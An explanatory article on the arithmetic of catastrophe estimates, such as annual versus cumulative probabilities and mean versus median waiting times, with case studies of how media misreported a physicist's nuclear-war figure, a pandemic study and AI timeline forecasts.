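# How journalists, officials and the public use, misread or ignore numerical estimates of catastrophe

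## What the figures say and how a yearly chance becomes a number of years

A numerical estimate of catastrophe is a figure for how likely a disaster is, or how soon it may come. Scientists, forecasters and government agencies produce these estimates for floods, earthquakes, asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war and, in recent years, the loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these events would kill many people without ending civilisation, while others would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Journalists, officials and the public usually see one number in a headline, interview or briefing, without the calculation behind it. They may repeat the number, act on it, cite it for support, alter it or ignore it. Uptake is a collective name for these responses.

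Whether a reader has understood a figure depends on what its author meant by it, which is often less obvious than it looks. A yearly chance of 2%, a wait of 34 years and a wait of 50 years can all express the same estimate.

### The kinds of figure

An annual probability is the chance that an event happens in a given year, if it has not already happened. A cumulative probability is the chance that it happens at least once within a stated period, such as a century. An expected-time figure expresses the risk as a date, such as "by 2027", or a number of years. The physicist David Gross gave a figure of "about 35 years" for nuclear war in an interview with Ghose, *'The chances of you living 50 years are very small'*.

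The return period, a term from hydrology and engineering, is the average interval between events of a given size. *Floods*, a guide from the United States Geological Survey (USGS), defines a 100-year flood as one with a 1% chance of happening in any year, and a 50-year flood as one with a 2% chance. It adds that "100-year floods can happen 2 years in a row". Researchers have studied in experiments how people misread the phrase "100-year flood".

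The debate about AI uses two more kinds of figure. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a defined level of ability, usually reported to the public as a year. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. People often give it without specifying a time period or defining "doom", and researchers' stated values run from below 0.01% to above 99%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave several numbers. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for the death of most humans within ten years of building powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. A journalist could report any of the three as his p(doom).

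### Where the figures come from

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Apart from a few purely philosophical arguments, such claims are based on counting past events, modelling, and expert judgement.

Counting past events works well where the record is long. For floods on a gauged river, hydrologists have decades of annual peaks. Nuclear war has no comparable record, so researchers count related events instead. Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, counted only two major nuclear crises, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the Soviet false alarm of 1983. That gives one complete interval of 21 years and one unfinished interval of 36 years, from 1983 to the time of writing. If crises arrive at a constant rate, the best-fitting mean time between them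 is the total time observed divided by the number of completed intervals. The result is (21 + 36) / 1 = 57 years, or about a 1.8% chance of a major crisis each year.

With only one crisis in 57 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average time between crises runs from about 10 years to more than 2,000. Because a crisis need not lead to war, Graves also had to judge how likely such a crisis was to end in nuclear war. He used a subjective probability, most likely between 0.3 and 0.6, and arrived at an 11% chance of nuclear war in the next 40 years. Multiplying his two stated inputs directly gives about 27%, and he refers readers to online articles and a software guide for the details of the calculation.

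A short record can also mislead when it contains no events. Beard and his co-authors imagine that asteroids of a certain size have a true 0.4% chance of striking each year. There would then be about a 67% chance of observing no strikes in a century, in which case an analyst who only counted strikes would put the rate at zero. Near misses can help fill the gap. The very worst events pose a further difficulty, because nobody would be alive to record a past extinction. Seth Baum, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, points out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so past event data cannot yield their probability.

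Modellers try to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by breaking it into steps that have precedents. If a nuclear war requires a crisis, then an escalation, then a decision to use nuclear weapons, its probability is the product of the probabilities of those steps, each conditional on the step before. A fault tree is a more elaborate version, a diagram in which "and" and "or" gates connect component failures to the failure of the whole system. Other modellers assume that the sizes of events follow a known curve and extend it from the small disasters on record to larger ones that have no record. These methods are transparent, but different inputs can produce very different results. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that laboratory influenza research sets off a pandemic, which used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million.

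Expert judgement ranges from one person's considered opinion to a survey of thousands. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources and found that 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. A probability based on such opinion is a degree of belief, whereas a probability of flooding can be a frequency in a record, though the two look identical in print.

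In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public key cryptography, arrives at a 1% yearly risk of nuclear deterrence failing by ruling out higher and lower values. Ten percent seems too high to him because the world has lived through about 60 years of deterrence without any use of nuclear weapons in war. At 10% a year, the probability of 60 such years would be about 0.2%. He thinks 0.1% is too low because it would imply that current policies could run for about 1,000 years, during which he would expect some ten crises on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis and a hundred lesser ones. He describes 1% as an order-of-magnitude estimate, with a range from roughly 0.3% to 3%.

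Hellman also concedes that nobody can tell 1% a year from 2%. Sixty years without nuclear war have a probability of about 55% if the annual probability is 1%, and about 30% if it is 2%. Neither result would be surprising, so the absence of war so far is little help in choosing between the two estimates, although using 1% instead of 2% doubles any waiting time calculated from it. Vinton Cerf, a co-inventor of the internet's basic protocols and Hellman's partner in the exchange, would rather not use the number. He worries that people will twist quantitative estimates to support whatever conclusion they want, and he thinks accounts of near misses are more persuasive.

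The method used to produce an estimate also affects how readily people accept it. Beard and colleagues observe that journalists and policymakers often receive an individual's opinion well, especially if that person is famous, and that it can be easier to win agreement for one known person's judgement than for a combined one. Yet the researchers rate individual judgement low for usefulness and very low for how it handles uncertainty.

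### From a yearly chance to a waiting time

Call the annual probability p, and suppose that it stays the same every year. This is the constant-rate assumption. Suppose also that the years are independent, so that a quiet year does not make the next one safer or more dangerous. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p. Getting through two years requires getting through both, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and so on:

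chance of no event in n years = (1 − p)^n

The cumulative probability, meaning the chance of at least one event in n years, is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the annual probability. Many people would instead multiply the annual probability by the number of years. Over short periods the error is small. At 2% a year, multiplication gives 20% over ten years and the formula gives 18.3%. Over 50 years multiplication gives 100%, which would make the event certain, but the correct answer is 64%.

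The formula also works in reverse. If C is the probability over n years, the constant annual probability is 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n). Graves uses this to convert published estimates of the risk of nuclear war to a common scale. For example, a 10% risk "in the next century or so" becomes about 0.105% a year. He then calculates what each annual figure implies for the 70 years from 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon, to 2019. One published upper limit of 7% a year implies a 99% chance that a nuclear war would already have happened, so Graves rejects it as a constant rate, although it could still be right for a single bad year.

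If an event has a chance p of happening each year, the mean waiting time is the average number of years until it happens. It is the sum of the chances of waiting into each year. The first year always counts, so it adds 1. A second year of waiting happens only if the event doesn't happen in the first, so it adds 1 − p. A third adds (1 − p)^2, and so on. The sum 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)^2 + … equals 1/p. At 2% a year that is 50 years, so a "50-year" event is just one with a 2% chance each year.

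The median time is the time by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. To find it, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.5 and solve for n:

median time = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For small p, the median is close to 0.69/p, or about seven tenths of the mean. The median and the mean are both correct answers to "how long until the event?", and at 2% a year they differ by about 16 years.

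| | p = 2% a year | p = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean waiting time | 50 years | 100 years |
| Median time | about 34 years | about 69 years |
| Chance of no event in 50 years | 36% | 61% |
| Chance of no event in 100 years | 13% | 37% |
| Chance of no event in 200 years | 1.8% | 13% |

The gap arises because a wait can't be shorter than zero but can be very long, and a few very long waits pull up the average. globxblog's *Hydrology basics, episode 2* (2022) shows this with a simulated river. The waits between 10-year floods averaged 10.3 years, close to the theoretical 10, but about two thirds of them were shorter than the mean, and the median was around 6 years. The floods came in clusters, with an occasional long wait between them. An event with any small, constant yearly probability has about a 63% chance of happening before its mean waiting time is up.

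The spread is also much wider than a single number of years suggests. At 2% a year, the event has a 10% chance of happening within about 5 years and a 10% chance of still not having happened after 114. The most likely single year (the mode) is the next one, because the event can come in a later year only if it has not come already. Its chance is 2% in year one, 1.96% in year two and 1.92% in year three, and the chance keeps falling after that. An estimate of 2% a year therefore gives a mode of one year, a median of 34 and a mean of 50.

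A constant rate also means that the mean waiting time does not shrink as quiet years pass. If 50 years go by without the event, the mean wait is still another 50 years. Mathematicians call this the memoryless property. *The Modelling of Random Phenomena* (2015) states formally that if m periods have passed without the event, the chance of waiting more than k further periods is the same as it was at the start. An expected time is therefore not a deadline. Someone who publishes "50 years" in 2026 and still believes in 2% a year in 2036 should publish "50 years" again, rather than 40.

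### When nobody is sure of the rate

These calculations assume that the yearly chance, p, is known. Nobody knows it for nuclear war, pandemics or AI, and that uncertainty does more than add a margin of error.

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the true annual probability is 0.2% or 2%. If it is 0.2%, the mean waiting time is 500 years and the median 346. If it is 2%, they are 50 and 34. To combine the two, one averages the chances of survival:

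chance of no event in n years = ½ × 0.998^n + ½ × 0.98^n

The mean waiting time is the average of 500 and 50, which is 275 years. The median is the n that makes the expression equal one half, about 90 years. The chance of the event within 35 years is the average of 7% and 51%, or about 29%. A journalist could truthfully report that this forecaster expects the catastrophe in 275 years, or that the forecaster sees a better than one in four chance of it within 35 years. Both reports would describe the same belief, but readers would probably react to them very differently.

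Averaging the two rates first, to 1.1% a year, and doing the arithmetic once gives a mean of 91 years and a median of 63, both too short. The 35-year probability comes out at 32%, which is close, but the error grows with the period. The chance of 200 years without the event is 34% if each rate is worked through separately and 11% if the rates are averaged first. The results differ because long periods without the event occur almost entirely in the low-rate case, and averaging the rates removes that case.

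Years without the event are also evidence about its rate. After 50 such years, the forecaster should no longer consider the two rates equally likely. The low rate now has a probability of about 71%, because 50 years without the event are much more likely under the low rate than the high one. The annual probability implied by the forecaster's beliefs has therefore dropped from 1.1% to about 0.7%, even if the world has become no safer. When the rate is uncertain, the memoryless property fails, and a forecaster who updates on the evidence will keep lowering the yearly figure for as long as the event doesn't happen.

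Real ranges are about as wide as the invented one. Hellman and Cerf published a range of 0.3% to 3% a year, which corresponds to median times from about 231 years down to about 23.

### Rates that change

The constant-rate assumption is often made for convenience. *Buffered environmental contours* (2019), a paper on structural design, calls independent and identical periods "a fairly strict assumption" but adopts it because designers use it so often.

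The yearly chance of a catastrophe can change over time. *The '100-year flood' fallacy* (Oleson, 2014) reports hydrologist Richard Vogel's view that paving over a city quickly makes its floods larger and more frequent, so maps of the 100-year flood zone should be dated. For nuclear war, Graves notes that the number of states with nuclear weapons rose from five in 1970 to nine after 2006, and concludes that any model with a constant or declining risk is probably wrong. He still used a constant rate for his first demonstration, as nearly everyone does.

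If the probability changes from year to year, the mean waiting time is no longer 1/p, since there is no single p. Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025), in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, give the general expression that replaces it. Writing p1 for the probability in the first year from now, p2 for the second and so on, the mean is

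1 × p1 + 2 × p2(1 − p1) + 3 × p3(1 − p1)(1 − p2) + …

The mean waiting time is a sum in which each term is a number of years multiplied by the chance that the event comes in exactly that year. If the annual probability changes over time, the sum depends on the year in which the count begins, so a return period without a starting date is incomplete. For example, if the annual probability is 2% for 15 years and 4% from then on, the mean waiting time is about 32 years, compared with 50 years at a constant 2%.

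If the annual probability falls quickly enough, the event may never happen. Suppose the probability is 2% this year and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, perhaps because governments keep improving their safeguards. The chance that the event ever happens is then only about 33%. The event has no median date, because the cumulative probability never reaches 50%. Its mean waiting time is infinite, because there is about a two-thirds chance that it never happens. *Convex Environmental Contours for Non-Stationary Processes* (2023), another paper on environmental extremes, includes the corresponding warning for engineers that a return period can be infinite even when the event has a high chance of occurring in finite time.

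Someone whose p(doom), or probability of an AI catastrophe, is 10% or 20% therefore has no median date for it, however soon they think the danger will come. They can give a median only on the condition that the catastrophe happens. In the example of the shrinking rate, that conditional median is about 12 years. This figure covers only the third of possible futures in which the catastrophe happens, so it would be badly misleading as a statement about the future as a whole.

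### Most likely year, median and mean in a skewed forecast

Forecasters of AI timelines rarely assume a constant rate. They usually expect the chance of a breakthrough to rise for some years and then tail off, which gives a curve with an early peak and a long slope to the right. The mode is the year at the peak. The median, the year by which half of the probability has accumulated, is later because much of the probability is in the long slope. The mean is normally later still, and it is infinite if the forecaster assigns any probability to "never".

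In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when an AI system would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year (the mode) was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that this would have happened by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenth of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord argues that neither 2028 nor 2030 sums up the forecast. If a forecaster says "4 years", he writes, almost everyone will hear something like "between 3 and 5 years", and so they will miss the one in ten chance of one year and the one in ten chance of more than 25.

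Ord's example is strongly skewed, and most of the curves he reproduces from other individuals and groups have the same general shape, stretched by different amounts. His own curve has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

Computer models add another statistic that readers can confuse with the rest. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, lists an "arrival date with median parameters" besides the modal year and the median arrival date. The modellers get this date by setting every input to its middle value and running the model once. They get the model's median arrival date by running it many times with inputs drawn from their whole range and taking the middle result. The two dates sometimes differ significantly, for the same reason that the midpoint rate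 of 1.1% in the nuclear example above gave a median of 63 years while the full calculation gave 90.

### The assumptions that any such figure carries

A numerical estimate of a catastrophe has a definite meaning only if its author has settled the following points, whether or not the author publishes them.

- Which event. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, a profile by a careers advice group, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20–50% and the existential risk from nuclear war at around 0.01%. The larger figure is at least 2,000 times the smaller, and both could pass as "the risk from nuclear war". With AI the threshold moves from one forecaster to the next. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast interview, Ord includes the forecasting of very different things in the same words among 14 common mistakes. His 2038 and Kokotajlo's 2030 are themselves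 dates for different levels of AI.

- Which statistic. A year can be a mode, a median, a mean or the output of one model run, and a number of years can be a mean or a median. In a survey it may be the median of many people's medians. Medians do not combine neatly, either: as Beard and colleagues point out, a group's median probability that superintelligence is developed and its median probability that superintelligence then causes extinction may not yield the group's median probability of extinction from superintelligence.

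- What period. Earthquake engineers design new buildings for shaking that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Oleson gives the equivalent return period as 2,475 years. Drop the words "in 50 years", let a reader supply "a year", and the same 2% becomes a 50-year event. A p(doom) with no period at all can't be converted into anything.

- A constant or a changing rate. At a constant 2% a year, the chance of the event within 35 years is 51%. If the rate begins at 2% and shrinks by a twentieth each year, it is 29%. Hellman was careful on this point: he offered his 1% as an estimate for the coming year, thought it reasonable to extend it over the next several decades, and said that over very long spans major events would change it.

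- Conditional on what policy. Beard and colleagues generally read risk assessments as assuming "business as usual", with people continuing to reduce the risk about as much as they did when the assessor made the estimate. They suspect that this overstates future risk, because it leaves out new technology and new rules, but they allow that economic development may make global systems more fragile and push the other way. P(doom) has a condition of its own, since some people state it on the supposition that somebody builds superintelligence and others fold in the chance that nobody does.

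- Whose judgement, and when. Hellman's 1% and Kokotajlo's 2030 are the views of particular people at particular dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), three months after the group had published its new model, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's timelines had become slightly shorter again.

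## Two estimates of 2% a year and the headlines they produced

Two widely reported estimates put the annual probability of a catastrophe at about 2%. The physicist David Gross gave one, for nuclear war, in interviews in April 2026. A study of historical epidemics published in August 2021 gave the other, for a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. Both reached the public as numbers of years, about 35 for nuclear war and 59 for the pandemic. Most of the gap arises because Gross's 35 is a median waiting time and the 59 is a mean. The means are 50 years for nuclear war and 59 for the pandemic, and the medians are about 34 and 41.

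### What Gross told Live Science

Gross shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the force that binds quarks together, and in April 2026 he received a $3 million Breakthrough Prize. Tia Ghose, an editor at the science news site Live Science, asked him whether physicists would be closer to a unified theory of the forces in 50 years. He replied that "the chances of you living 50 [more] years are very small" and that, because of the danger of nuclear war, "you have about 35 years". The 50-year period came from her question, not from a calculation by Gross.

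When Ghose asked him to explain, Gross called the figure "a crude estimate". He said that even after the Cold War, when arms control treaties were in force, there were estimates of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. The treaties have since disappeared and relations between the nuclear powers have worsened, so he thought 2% more likely. He said he would like to have a solid estimate and that the true figure might be higher. He derived an "expected lifetime" of about 35 years from the 2% figure.

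In probability theory, an expected value is an average, and at 2% a year the average wait is 50 years. Gross was evidently giving the median, which is about 34 years, or 35 with the usual shortcut for a half-life. An average wait of 35 years would require an annual probability of about 2.9%.

Live Science made matters worse by adding a two-sentence explanation in square brackets. The first sentence defines the expected lifetime as "the average time" until a nuclear war. The second compares the calculation to that for the half-life of a radioactive material, but a half-life is a median, the time in which half of a large number of atoms decay. The online copy of the interview carried no correction as of 23 April 2026.

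At 2% a year, the chance of 50 years without a nuclear war is 36%, so "very small" doesn't fit the estimate either. For that chance to be one in twenty, the annual probability would have to be about 5.8%, almost three times Gross's figure. Later in the interview he called humanity's chance of lasting 100 years "very small" and its chance of lasting 200 "infinitesimal". At 2% a year, those chances are 13% and just under 2%, even assuming that any nuclear war would end humanity.

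That assumption is the largest step in Gross's argument, and he did not mention it in the interview. His 2% is the chance of a nuclear war in a given year. Saying "you have about 35 years" assumes that the war would kill the person he is talking to, and extending the estimate to the survival of humanity assumes that it would kill everyone. He went on to suggest that other civilisations in the galaxy are silent because they have killed themselves.

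### The same estimate on other occasions

A month earlier, Gross had used the correct term for the number, "half-life". Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*, translated from the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, quotes the end of a lecture he gave in Erlangen in March: "The half-life of humanity is currently around 35 years." The article then explains this as a 50% chance that humans will be extinct in a little over three decades. If only one nuclear war in ten killed everyone, the chance that a first war would happen within 35 years and cause extinction would be about 5%.

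In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’*, an interview about the Breakthrough Prize, Gross asked the journalist Lee Billings what he thought the "mean lifetime" of his two sons, aged 11 and 6, would be. He told Billings that a 1% annual chance of nuclear war implies a mean lifetime of 67 years for someone born today, and that a 2% chance implies about 35 years for the boys. Physicists normally use "mean lifetime" for the average, but Gross's numbers are again close to the medians.

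A child's average lifespan would differ from both the mean and the median wait for a nuclear war, because people also die of other causes. Suppose a newborn would otherwise live to exactly 80, and any nuclear war would kill the child at once. The average lifespan would then be about 55 years if the chance of war were 1% a year, and about 40 if it were 2%.

Gross did tell Billings two things missing from the Live Science interview. He said his figures assumed that people would die if a nuclear war occurred, which he thought "a pretty safe assumption". He also said that the boys' mean lifetime might be 35 years "unless something is done", and that cutting the annual risk to 0.1% could give humanity a few hundred years to solve its other problems. Readers of the Billings interview could therefore see that the number of years depends on policy. Near the end, though, Gross mentioned a possible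 small nuclear war that would kill "only" a few hundred million people. Most of the world would survive such a war, so his assumption does not hold for every war he had in mind.

In July he again spoke of a half-life. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026), a press release from an annual gathering of laureates and young scientists, gives his estimate of the annual probability of nuclear war as around 2% and quotes him as putting the "half-life of civilization" at 34 years. He added that the listeners' lives would be much shorter "with a probability of one half". The mathematics was now right, but what was said to end had changed from humanity in March to "you" in April and civilisation in July, even though the 2% was always the probability of a nuclear war.

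### Where the 1% came from

Gross named no source for the older 1% in the Live Science interview, but he credited it to "serious experts during the 20th century" when speaking to Billings. In *The world needs you*, a report on the Lindau meeting for the Indian online magazine Mahabahu, Konsevych (2026) writes that Gross referred there to an estimate attributed to William Perry, a former US defence secretary. Martin Hellman argues for the same figure, but his analysis dates from 2008, so he cannot be the expert Gross remembered if the estimate dates from the last century. Before making his analysis, Hellman searched the literature and consulted specialists, and found no study that estimated the failure rate of nuclear deterrence.

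In that first analysis, Hellman examined only one way deterrence could fail and estimated the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 0.02% to 0.5% a year. He regarded this as a lower bound because it left out every other path to war. The 1% figure came from a simpler argument. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable nuclear risks*, he describes asking people how long nuclear deterrence could last before failing if nothing changed. Almost all of them thought 10 years was too short and 1,000 years too long, which left 100 years as the nearest power of ten.

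The 1% therefore comes at least partly from a number of years. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, a Stanford course handout, calls such a number a "time horizon" and treats it as a mean waiting time. Gross instead used the rule for the median to turn his doubled risk back into years.

In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, a submission to a National Academies study of nuclear risk, Hellman (2020) reports an informal poll of about 1,000 people over ten years. The vast majority agreed with his upper and lower bounds, with rare exceptions in both directions. He also cites a more formal poll from 2018 with similar results. These answers show that many people find his bounds reasonable, but they are weak evidence about the risk itself because few respondents could have had special knowledge of it.

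Hellman confined his estimate to full-scale nuclear war and left the risk of limited wars for later studies. He thinks the risk has varied enormously over time. In the book chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he writes that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of deterrence. He still assumed a constant rate for the future because nobody can say when the next such month will come. In the same chapter, he refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" without stating a period, because he thinks it makes no sense without one.

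Hellman also had a different purpose from Gross. He wanted to know which of two former US defence secretaries was right about nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara had said that the combination of nuclear weapons and human fallibility would eventually destroy nations, while James Schlesinger expected to rely on deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". An estimate within a factor of ten was good enough to decide between them. Even the low end of Hellman's range, a third of a percent a year, gives a 25% chance of nuclear war over an 85-year life, and the high end of 3% gives 92%.

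The estimate is good enough to settle that argument, but too imprecise to support a countdown. Gross's 2% lies inside Hellman's range, and Hellman himself says nobody can distinguish it from 1%. Gross doubled the rate because of his view of world politics. That is a reasonable basis for a personal judgement, but the doubling alone halved the number of years.

### What the later reports kept

Four of the reports in the table below are based on the Live Science interview. Konsevych wrote about the July meeting, and the Scientific American article is about the March lecture. The table records whether each report gave the 2% figure, whether it warned that the estimate was rough, whether it mentioned the assumption that the risk stays the same, and what it described as ending.

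| Report | 2% a year | Warning that it is rough | Constant rate | What ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV | Yes | "Crude" and "not a rigorous estimate" | Partly ("if current trends continue") | Humanity |
| Seddon | Yes | "Not a rigorous estimate" | No | Humanity |
| Slashdot | Yes | Neither phrase | No | Humankind |
| MEAWW | Yes | "Not a rigorous estimate" | No | Humanity |
| Konsevych | No, only the older 1% | Yes, in other words | Yes | Civilisation |
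| Scientific American, on the lecture | Yes | No | No | The human species |

News reports kept the 2% estimate much better than one might expect. The first four all quote it, along with the "1-in-50 chance every year" and the 35-year figure, but none mentions that 35 years is not the average wait.

NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reproduced Gross's answer almost in full, including both of his warnings. It still opened by describing humanity as facing "an existential catastrophe within roughly 35 years", a phrase he did not use in the interview. NDTV's condition that current trends continue is closer to assuming a constant rate than anything in the other three reports based on Live Science. It isn't quite the same, because Gross described a trend of rising risk.

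*Nobel Peace Prize winner has chilling warning for when humanity will end* (Seddon, 2026), published by the entertainment site LADbible, gives the wrong prize in its headline and a photo caption, though the text correctly says that Gross won the physics prize. The mistake matters because readers might suppose that a peace laureate has special knowledge of war. Seddon also turned the waiting time into a date, writing that in Gross's view it is "unlikely that any of us will survive past the year 2060". At 2% a year, the chance of reaching 2060 without a nuclear war is about 50%. Seddon therefore described an even chance as unlikely, and treated a nuclear war as if it would kill everyone.

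The technology forum Slashdot made the strongest claim of all in its headline, *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years*. Its summary quotes the 2% and all of Live Science's bracketed explanation, and later includes Gross's wish for a solid estimate, but it cuts "crude" and "not a rigorous estimate". In the comments, several readers supplied what the headline had left out. Some objected that a nuclear war would not end humankind. One wrote that Gross felt 1% was too low, made it 2% and extrapolated, which is a fair account of his method. Others argued that a probability for a single event is meaningless, and another reader replied with a question about Russian roulette.

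MEAWW's *Nobel physicist links Iran war to rising nuclear threat* also kept the 2% but described Gross as predicting an existential catastrophe within 35 years. In the Live Science transcript, Gross says "I feel it's not a rigorous estimate, that the chances are more likely 2%". MEAWW and LADbible both dropped the comma, which makes the sentence hard to follow and his warning that the estimate isn't rigorous easy to miss.

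Konsevych omits the 2% estimate but keeps the qualifications. She explains that if the risk stayed at 1% a year, civilisation would have about a one-in-two chance of surviving for roughly 70 years, which is correct if a nuclear war would end civilisation. She then writes that Gross thought the present risk might be higher, and quotes his half-life of 34 years, which comes from the 2% estimate. She adds that he did not offer it as a precise forecast, and quotes him as saying that it could be shorter or longer than 34 years.

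A few writers also changed the cause. NewsX's *Who Is David Gross* lists rising temperatures and environmental damage among his reasons, then adds weapons of mass destruction as a further risk. 24 Канал's *Нобелівський лауреат вважає, що людство не проживе більше 50 років* (2026), a Ukrainian report from late September, puts the climate crisis alongside nuclear weapons. In the Live Science interview, Gross cited climate change as a danger that scientists had persuaded people to act on. He told Billings that a changing climate "by itself can't kill all of humanity".

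The headlines were generally worse than the stories beneath them. *Nobel Physicist Predicts ‘End-Date’ For Modern Civilization*, in the newsletter globalcommunityweekly, reprints an article from the site Modernity.news that gives the 2% and compares the calculation to radioactive half-life, which implies no fixed end date. The best-labelled version, *Un Nobel de Física hizo una cuenta sobre cuánto tiempo podría quedarle* (Parolari, 2026), appeared on the Spanish edition of Gizmodo five months after the interview. Its headline quotes the "very small" chances, and the summary directly below describes a simple calculation about the risk of nuclear war that Gross admits is not a scientific prediction.

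### A pandemic every 59 years

The pandemic estimate had a much stronger basis than Gross's. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues analysed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and effective treatments had changed the course of disease. For the 182 epidemics with a known death toll and duration, they calculated intensity, the number of deaths per year as a share of the world's population.

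Their method separates how severe epidemics are from how often they start. Severity follows a single curve with a long tail, so very severe epidemics are rarer than mild ones, but not vastly rarer. The researchers assumed this curve stays the same over time. The number of new epidemics per year had varied ninefold, so they calculated it separately for each 20-year period. They estimated today's risk by combining the curve with the number of epidemics observed from 2000 to 2019.

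They then applied the method to COVID-19, which had killed about 3.5 million people in its first 72 weeks, an intensity of 0.33 deaths a year per thousand people. An epidemic at least that intense has a mean recurrence time of 59 years. But lockdowns and other measures had prevented many deaths, and other modelling had suggested that in some countries an unchecked epidemic would have killed up to eight times as many people. Marani and colleagues therefore also considered an epidemic eight times as intense, which has a mean recurrence time of 209 years.

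The well-known figure of 38% is the chance of at least one epidemic of this second, much worse kind in a lifetime, which the researchers took to be 100 years "for simplicity". The table shows what the paper's recurrence times imply if the annual probability stays constant.

| Epidemic at least as intense as | Mean recurrence time | Annual probability | Chance in 21 years | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
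| COVID-19 as it happened | 59 years | 1.7% | 30% | 82% |
| COVID-19 if left unchecked | 209 years | 0.5% | 10% | 38% |
| The Spanish flu of 1918–20 | 400 years | 0.25% | 5% | 22% |

Duke University's press release put the annual probability of a pandemic like COVID-19 at about 2%, and gave someone born in 2000 a 38% chance of having experienced one "by now". The 2% is the first row's 1.7%, rounded up, and it agrees with the release's figure of 59 years. The 38% matches the second row, where it is the chance of a far deadlier epidemic over a whole century. Someone born in 2000 was about 21 in August 2021. At 2% a year, the chance over 21 years is 35%, close enough to 38% that the claim looks right.

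The mistake is easier to see over a longer period. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one such pandemic in an 80-year life is about 80%, twice the lifetime figure in the paper. Both numbers can be correct because they refer to different events. Someone who lives for 80 years will probably see another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 was, and has roughly a one in three chance of seeing one as bad as COVID-19 could have been.

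The researchers blurred the two before the press office did. In the short statement of significance at the head of the paper, they give 38% as the lifetime probability of "pandemics similar to COVID-19" without mentioning that they had multiplied the intensity by eight. They mention this only at the end of the discussion section.

The constant-rate assumption had a similar history. The paper mainly argues that the rate of epidemics is not constant, and it criticises the standard method for assuming that it is. To produce a lifetime figure that people could grasp, the researchers assumed a constant likelihood anyway, and said so. They also calculated that the lifetime figure would rise to 76% if new diseases emerged three times as often, which they thought possible in the coming decades given recent trends.

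The release also estimated that a pandemic would cause human extinction within 12,000 years, a figure that does not appear in the paper. Extending the paper's curve to an epidemic that kills everyone within a year gives a similar figure, a recurrence time of between 15,000 and 20,000 years. Such an epidemic would be about 175 times as intense as the Spanish flu. Nothing in the record shows that the curve holds at that intensity, and the record ends before modern medicine, so the extinction estimate is far weaker than the 59-year estimate in the same release.

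Yet the release also contained the best warning in either case, from Gabriel Katul, one of the paper's authors, against treating a return period as a stretch of safety. With a recurrence time of 59 years, there is still about a 16% chance that the next pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 begins within ten years of the last. Live Science included no comparable warning with Gross's 35 years. Ghose's follow-up question was why Gross thought people would blow themselves up within that time.

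### Where the losses began

Scientists made several of the most serious errors and omissions before any reporter was involved. Gross called a median an expected lifetime, and he moved from nuclear war to the death of his listeners and the end of humanity without pointing out the steps between them. Journalists who quoted him accurately repeated both problems. NDTV's readers got every warning he gave but could not tell that 35 years was the median rather than the expected lifetime. In the pandemic case, the scientists dropped the word "unchecked" from their own summary.

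Duke's press office gave the wrong period for the 38% and added the extinction estimate, but it also included Katul's warning. The Lindau press office put the half-life of civilisation in its headline but kept the 2% chance of nuclear war in the text, so a careful reader could reconstruct the claim.

Most of what the newsrooms added made the claim sound more certain or authoritative. Live Science added the word "average", LADbible added the date and the Peace Prize, and Slashdot added a prediction that humankind won't survive. A reporter could have caught the error in the 35-year figure by dividing 1 by 0.02, which gives 50. The mix-up over the 38% was much harder to spot, because a reporter would have had to read the paper.

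## AI arrival dates: how a most likely year was reported as a prediction

David Gross's estimate of 35 years was a median, but Live Science explained it as an average. A similar problem arose with the best-known forecast of powerful AI, whose title gave the mode, the single most likely year.

### The scenario and the year in its title

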